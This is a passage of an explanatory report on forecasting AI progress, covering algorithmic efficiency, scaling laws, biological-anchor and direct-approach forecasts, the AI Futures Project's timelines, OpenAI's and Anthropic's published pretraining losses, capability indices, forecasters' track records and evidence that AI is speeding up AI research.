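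The highest estimates of algorithmic progress often measure catching up with existing models rather than advancing the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute anyone has needed to match a level of ability that others had already reached. Between 2023 and 2025, this fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A developer who is catching up can save a great deal of compute by training on the outputs of a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The first developer to reach a new level has no stronger model to learn from. A forecast of the frontier should therefore use a lower rate, while a forecast of when smaller companies will match today's leaders could use the higher one.

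### Better data or better models

Ho points out that a tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 imply a millionfold gain, yet both are transformers with broadly similar designs. One explanation, which Beren Millidge had already suggested in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), is that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Millidge based this on experience and did not give detailed evidence.

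*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Because the training texts differed, they couldn't compare the models by loss, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

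At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since a simple sum of the two effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Their product is a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below Ho's historical estimate.

The small scale of a 10¹⁹ FLOP run limits the conclusion, because it makes data look more important than it would in a frontier run. GPT-6 Astra's run used about 94 million times as much compute. Patel and Han argue that much research on models is meant to make very large runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and small runs don't have those problems. Some designs also gain more at larger scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model can absorb mediocre text and may do worse if strict filtering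 leaves so little that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times.

At least one effect works in the other direction. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, the best run at 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. A run of 10²³ FLOP would have to go through OpenWebText more than 60 times. The experiment could therefore show the benefit of cleaner text but hardly any of the benefit of more text.

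The distinction matters for forecasting because the two sources of progress may run out at different times. Developers can gain only so much from filtering the same internet data, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can provide further gains. But AI systems could run experiments comparing datasets by themselves, so progress on data might speed up as research is automated.

### The scaling paradox

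Inputs have to grow this fast because each increase lowers the loss so little. By Kaplan's exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, which is the core of Toby Ord's scaling paradox. Ord adds in the essay for Forethought that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly 70 times the compute of the model before, and that people in any other field would certainly hope for a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources.

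Ord thinks better methods don't remove the difficulty, because they reduce the compute needed for every level of quality by the same factor and leave the steepness of the curve unchanged. That is true of many improvements but not of the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Ord accepts that a small fall in loss can matter greatly, for example when a model must get every step of a long task right. He adds that even enormous costs might be worth paying if AI could do more than half of all human work, and that if revenue rises faster than costs, the revenue from each training run can fund the next.

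Revenue so far supports the economic version. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, find that the leading developer's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. At the index's recent pace, revenue grows roughly tenfold a year, while the cost of a training run rises 3.5-fold. They warn that factors besides ability also drive revenue, such as the share of compute a company devotes to serving customers.

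Progress can be steady over time even when returns on compute are poor. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the re-fitted Chinchilla law implies that the loss above the floor falls by 38% every year. The decline is steady only because effective compute grows exponentially, and it would slow as soon as that growth slowed.

### Biological anchors

The best-known long-range forecast to use this reasoning is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how it begins, with the computing power of the human brain. In outline, the whole method is:

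1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network of similar capacity with current methods. Do the same for other biological reference points, such as all the computation in the history of evolution, and take a weighted average.
3. Lower the requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
4. Project how much compute developers will be able to afford, and find the year in which it meets the requirement.

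Cotra's forecast centred on the early 2050s. Nobody can measure the compute in the second step, so Cotra had to choose the anchors and their weights by judgement, and critics focused on those choices. The larger error turned out to be in the third step, in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra based this rate mainly on a study of six image classifiers, then adjusted it downwards, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

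Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly close, but algorithmic progress was about 200% a year instead of the 30% she expected.

In a simplified calculation, the training runs of 2020 fell about twelve orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Closing that gap takes 22 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress shortens the wait to 13 years. A tenfold error in the anchor moves the date by only about one year at the faster rate, so such doubtful anchors did comparatively little harm.

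When another researcher put the observed growth rates into a later version of the model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the original forecast was about twenty years too late. That conclusion compares the forecast with newer forecasts, because human-level AI as the model defines it doesn't exist yet. Only the growth rates have been tested against events. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that it was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges.

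### The direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the direct approach, which bases the compute estimate on the scaling law instead of the brain. The loss above the floor is the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gains when telling a model's text from human text. The lower it is, the more text the judge needs. If a model could write something as long as a research paper without the judge noticing, it could presumably do the intellectual work of writing one. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to train such a model.

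Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has a loss 0.095 nats per token above the floor. The judge needs 4.6 nats of evidence to go from even odds to 99% confidence, so about 48 tokens are enough. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, the loss above the floor would have to be about 200 times smaller, which would take around 10³⁸ FLOP.

Human readers are far from ideal judges, so the forecaster has to choose a factor for how much more text they need than an ideal judge would. A factor of 50 lowers the compute requirement by nearly ten orders of magnitude, to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which brings the date forward by about eight years at 15-fold growth a year. The result also depends on the fitted floor, which is very uncertain.

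Barnett and Besiroglu meant the result as an upper bound on the compute required, since a model might do useful work long before its writing passes for human. No one has yet trained a model large enough to test the bound. But o3 did far better than GPT-4o although the two had almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that dates calculated from pretraining loss alone will be too late.

### The AI Futures Project's model

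The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over building AI. Its first milestone is the automated coder, a system so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast requires an estimate of how much effective compute this takes. At first, the project based this estimate on METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. But nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

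In August 2026, the group gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift in excess of 1 must therefore grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date is November 2027. With a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it is spring 2030.

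Turning compute into dates relies on judgement where measurement falls short. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift from AI at about 4 on average, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, with a known downward bias. Kokotajlo chose a value in between. Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizon gave nearly the same date, which gave him some confidence, but one person had chosen the inputs to all three. The group also assumes that the Epoch index rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, though it concedes that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability is "increasingly fraught".

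The group has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

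The largest revision came next. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

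Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Most of their simpler extrapolations point to the second half of 2027, and one based on reported labour uplift gives mid-2028. When they keep only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher moves to February 2027. Several of these methods draw on the same evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think such errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

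### When AI speeds up its own development

The worked example at the start of this section assumed fixed growth rates. If AI helps with research, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how capable AI already is, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict. In a simple model of this effect, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress starts at tenfold a year. Each tenfold rise in effective compute then increases the pace of algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude per year, by a fixed fraction of its starting value.

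| Added pace per tenfold rise | Time to a hundredfold rise | Time to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 3.5 years |
| 25% | 12 months | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 11 months | 2.0 years |

The feedback hardly changes the near forecast but moves the distant one a year and a half earlier. Early data would also help little in choosing between the rows, because the curves only separate clearly later.

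Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the METR estimate is strong evidence for the first link but much weaker evidence about the second, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. It doesn't rule out that a shortage of compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and methods that help only in larger runs could lower that limit.

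With a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the efficiency of AI software. If it produced less than a doubling, progress would fade. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Other factors may also slow progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report arguing that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model originally assumed that new methods take effect at once. When the group added the time needed to train a new AI model with those methods, the forecast showed somewhat slower acceleration.

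## Checking forecasts against the record of frontier models

For more than three years after GPT-4, outsiders could compare forecasts of AI progress only with benchmark scores and product releases, because the leading companies kept their training losses secret. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their main models. Both series bend downwards in 2026, but the usual measures of ability do not.

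### The published losses

Pachocki released OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026, partly to argue for shared safety limits based on them. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

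Two days later, Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses by release date. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold acceleration. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

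A forecaster who had extended the first line from GPT-4 would have expected a loss of 0.76 in about January 2030. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Starting from 0.76, frontier models would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, or in about three years or more at the old one.

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but its curve bends less than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

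### Why the loss began to fall faster

The least exciting explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it had much more computing power than its earlier runs had used. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the saved-up improvements and enlarge its runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three to four months.

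AI systems may also have done some of the research, but the timing makes them an unlikely cause of the first drop. A model released in February 2026 depends on pretraining research from 2025, when AI agents were less capable. dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in results. AI could still have contributed to the later part of the decline. A backlog would eventually run out, whereas AI-assisted research should keep the decline steep or make it steeper. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model, which METR left out of its fit. If there was a backlog, OpenAI had apparently not exhausted it by November.

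Changes in the training data could produce a similar bend. Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's newer models learn from more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov checked for this kind of problem by measuring the losses of 19 open-weight models on ordinary web text, code and miscellaneous text that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the estimated relation between loss and ability was much the same for each. This weakens Ord's objection, although OpenAI could have changed its mixture of text more than the open-weight developers did.

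Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The change of tokeniser before GPT-4o came nearly two years too early to cause the bend, but it could have exaggerated the bend. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token contains more information, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. If tokens became 5% longer on OpenAI's code, about 0.045 nats of real progress would be missing from an uncorrected series, or two years' worth at the old rate. The first line would look too flat, which would make the second look too steep by comparison.

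A backlog at OpenAI fits the evidence best, because it explains both the long flat stretch and the milder bend at Anthropic, which had less catching up to do. But this comparison involves only two companies, and the second line in METR's fit covers only about nine months.

### Why a plot against dates cannot test the law

A scaling law relates loss to effective compute, but the plot relates loss to dates, so the bend is not evidence against the law. How quickly loss falls over time depends on how much a company enlarges its runs and improves its methods, and loss stays flat if the company does neither. A curve of loss over time could therefore have almost any downward shape without contradicting the law.

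Working backwards from the losses to the inputs also requires knowing the floor for OpenAI's code. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as effective compute to the power −0.178, as in the re-fitted Chinchilla law. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 13 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.50, about 41 times if it is 0.60, and about 125 times if it is 0.65. The exponent for code may also differ from the one for DeepMind's text.

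Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. That plot still wouldn't be a proper test, because OpenAI changed its recipe from one model to the next. Each recipe has its own curve, so the thirteen models give roughly one point per curve.

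Outsiders could test the law only if OpenAI published the small runs it used to plan each large model, the loss it predicted from them and the date of the prediction. They could then count how often the final loss came close to the predicted one. Parameter and token counts would show whether each run was compute-optimal, and losses per byte of text would allow comparisons between models with different tokenisers. OpenAI presumably has most of these numbers already, since it made such a forecast for GPT-4.

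### The slowdown of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters then quoted Ilya Sutskever, formerly one of the strongest believers in scaling, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI had judged the model mainly by its loss on held-out internal code, because models may have seen the questions in public benchmarks during training.

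Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) help explain why. Epoch AI gives it 137.6, the highest of any model in its series without built-in reasoning, but o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. The table combines Epoch's scores with OpenAI's losses.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 126.2 |
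| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5's | 158.7 |

The reports were right about pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and even GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. But the ECI rose by 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the many readers who concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing were wrong. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 two months before the first of these reports.

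The loss fell quickly in 2026, so it was also wrong to conclude that pretraining had reached its limit. OpenAI's best loss did stay about the same for more than a year after GPT-4.5, so for OpenAI, at least, Raschka overstates the case when he says that pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring compared with the work on reasoning. But OpenAI had not kept enlarging its pretraining runs during that time, so it did not meet the condition in a forecast such as "if we spend X, the loss will be Y."

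OpenAI has not published the loss it expected for GPT-4.5, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model matched its forecast. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. Even if the training run went exactly to plan, the product could have disappointed people who expected too much from a small fall in loss.

### How researchers measure ability

Both sides of this argument rely on the ECI. To calculate a model's score, Epoch AI uses at least four benchmark results, drawn from a pool of more than three dozen tests. The statistical method comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, and finds the values that best reproduce the known scores:

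expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 would score 27%, one with 140 would score 50%, and one with 150 would score 73%. The method can compare two models that have never been run on the same benchmark, provided that results from other models link their benchmarks. The formula determines only differences in ability, so Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

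METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. METR estimates how long each software task takes a skilled person, lets AI models attempt the tasks and fits a curve to each model's successes:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

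Estimating the horizon h requires tasks both shorter and longer than h, and METR is running out of tasks that are too hard for the models. According to Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of METR's Ajeya Cotra, the test suite had 19 tasks of more than eight hours in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI also reports, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

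The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. An error that affects every task equally cancels out of the growth rate, but one that grows with task length would not, which could happen if METR used stronger engineers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

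### When the trends changed

All three measures have sped up, though not at the same time.

| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend | Approximate break |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | April 2024 |
| METR time horizon | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.022 lower a year | 0.156 lower a year | February 2026 |

The figures for the ECI come from Epoch AI, and those for the time horizon from *METR Time Horizons*. At tenfold growth a year, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, compared with about seven and a half months before. This change is much larger than the 40% speed-up from October 2024 that Epoch AI found in the same benchmark. The size of the change evidently depends on the choice of tasks, models and break point.

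Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested such claims by forecasting. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, measured how well they predicted later models, then added another observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the data don't establish what kind of growth this is.

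The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would have had to know that reasoning models were coming to give them a separate line.

A fourth index, based on the unusual machine-learning problems in WeirdML, had not accelerated by April 2026. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not focused on such tasks in reinforcement learning. The index also had only about a year of earlier data, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so progress on work that is harder to grade may have been slower.

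*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and could no longer grow faster than total compute. The ECI showed no sign of this by mid-2026. The record score rose by 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year.

### Ability has no natural scale

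Saying that ability has "doubled its pace" assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal progress. If the best models score 130, 140 and 150 in successive years, progress on the index is steady. But a researcher could just as well use a scale that doubles with every ten points, on which the same models would score 1, 2 and 4 and progress would be accelerating. Both scales put the models in the same order and can reproduce the same benchmark scores. Progress on the index may also tend to look linear because, as dprkay suggests, researchers design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

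The difficulty of tasks for AI does not rise evenly with their length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easy range in about 2023 and 2024, so the rapid growth in their horizons since then is more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

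Very long tasks may distort the scale in the opposite direction. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that people can usually divide a month-long project into smaller parts, unlike the debugging of a single failing test. If a year-long project is mostly a collection of one- or two-week tasks, a model that masters those tasks could go from a horizon of weeks to one of years with little further improvement.

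The objection about scale weakens a claim of gradual acceleration more than a claim of a sudden break. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't remove a sharp corner, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the corner by the same factor. The ECI has no such corner in early 2026. If METR's two-line fit is right, OpenAI's loss does, and something other than the choice of scale must explain the difference.

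### Why loss and ability disagree

In a research note on 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Only the first affects pretraining loss, but both affect benchmark scores, because the ECI and METR's own capability index let models use output tokens flexibly. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Techkoll describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports.

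On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly by using tokens better in 2024 and 2025, while the loss hardly moved. In 2026 the loss started to fall quickly, and gains from using more tokens presumably slowed. Total improvement could then have stayed steady. That would be quite a coincidence, though less of one if the two sources of improvement compete for the same researchers and chips. METR could test the hypothesis by giving every model the same limited number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should accelerate in 2026 even though the ordinary index doesn't.

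The disagreement supports Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, but their ECI scores are 21 points apart, about the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Before 2026, nobody had published a forecast that a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code would bring solutions to open mathematical problems. OpenAI's expectation of "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 is a prediction of this type, but it is too vague to score. A useful version would name the tasks and the success rates before anyone trained the model.

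*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss is therefore useful for comparing models over many years.

### People's forecasts and the outcomes

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. Google's Minerva model achieved this by training further on mathematical text and taking the most common of many answers to each problem. With one attempt per problem it solved about a third, still far above the forecast. The forecasters had missed the effects of specialised data and extra compute at the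 time of answering, which scaling laws for pretraining also leave out.

The forecasters were closer on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on robustness, the ability of image classifiers to resist deliberately altered pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Knowledge of the field helped, but most experts still expected slower progress than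 occurred.

Forecasts about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, were both too optimistic and too pessimistic. The best models at first solved less than 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to remain beyond AI for at least several years. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. That figure was too optimistic for the version OpenAI released, which solved only about 10% in Epoch's own test. But by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the hardest tier, and Epoch declared that tier saturated.

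More recent forecasters knew about these mistakes and had better trend data, but some still predicted too little progress. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20. Allowing for a possible speed-up, she chose a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Planned Obsolescence called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be above 100 hours by December. Cotra doubted that METR would be able to measure horizons that long, so the new guess may be impossible to score.

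Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as *AI 2027* did for 2025. Its errors were smaller than those in forecasts of MATH scores, and it predicted a sequence of events, including how fast AI would speed up its own development.

Most of the forecasts in this record that were too low concern mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted. A forecaster who responded by raising every prediction would do better on the next mathematics benchmark but might do worse on robustness or on work without a clear right answer.

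### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. According to Globaia's summary, METR also saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. It called the risk of even faster acceleration significant.

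The assessment covers one company and rests on a subjective estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

METR was able to publish a graph of Anthropic's version of the ECI that includes some unreleased models. dprkay redrew it with other trend lines. METR's later line rises by about 29 points a year. If Mythos, a new and larger class of model, brought a single jump in ability, the slope afterwards is only 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research raises the ratio to 1.69. Both versions still show an acceleration, but it is smaller than METR's, and the error bars are wide enough that some of it could be noise.

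Even a real doubling might have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Of the 11 researchers quoted in its report, two mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic may also have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In support of this, nostalgebraist notes that nobody attributed OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time.

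Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

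AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. If coding takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes coding twice as fast, the project takes 85% as long, a speed-up of 18%. This would add about 2.5 points a year to an index that normally rises 14, and the uncertainty in a single model's ECI score is often about that large. DeepMind could therefore have had a speed-up of that size and been unable to detect it, but a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic would have been easy to detect.

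On 29 November the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks since the October report, or he may have been counting useful help that the report did not class as a significant speed-up. He also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic. An update to the October report's index would be better evidence than the interview.

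Use of AI inside the laboratories is growing. From a chart that OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that token use by its researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day. The dollar figure assumes that OpenAI counts tokens at the prices its customers pay. The estimate doesn't show how much sooner the researchers finish their projects, which would require comparing similar projects done with and without AI.

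## Committing money and researchers to the curve

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The directors, investors and lenders who approve such sums mostly can't judge a training recipe. With a scaling law, a research team can show them a graph in which loss fell as expected when compute increased in the past, and mark the next model further along the line.

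### What a loss forecast is worth to an investor

Bowman (2023) points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that predictions this precise are unusual in software and are a powerful tool for driving investment. A team can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it will produce something of economic value. The forecast takes little compute. Bowman estimates that the small models used to predict GPT-4's loss took about 0.1% of the resources that the final model needed.

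Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs the rival company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love the pretraining recipe because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). The alternative is to tell researchers to come up with something. A manager who must account for the money may prefer a small, certain improvement to a large, uncertain one.

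The forecast removes only some of the risk. A hypothetical training run costs $500 million and earns $2 billion if its model sells, or nothing if it doesn't.

| Chance that the run works | Chance that a working model sells | Expected revenue | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $400 million | −$100 million |
| 95% | 40% | $760 million | $260 million |
| 95% | 20% | $380 million | −$120 million |

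A good scaling law can raise the chance that a training run works from 50% to 95%, which turns a bad investment into a good one. But investors can't use it to work out whether a working model has a 40% or a 20% chance of selling, and that matters just as much. Bowman says a laboratory paying for a larger model is buying "a mystery box", because it can expect valuable new abilities without knowing which ones. Researchers apparently discovered GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples only after OpenAI had trained it, and its ability to reason step by step only months after its release.

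The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-4.5 as an example of the gap between technical and commercial success. OpenAI discontinued the model even though, according to the report, its improvements were consistent with scaling laws. Outsiders can't check this claim without OpenAI's original forecast, but GPT-4.5 did have a lower loss than any earlier OpenAI model.

### Data centers and bonds

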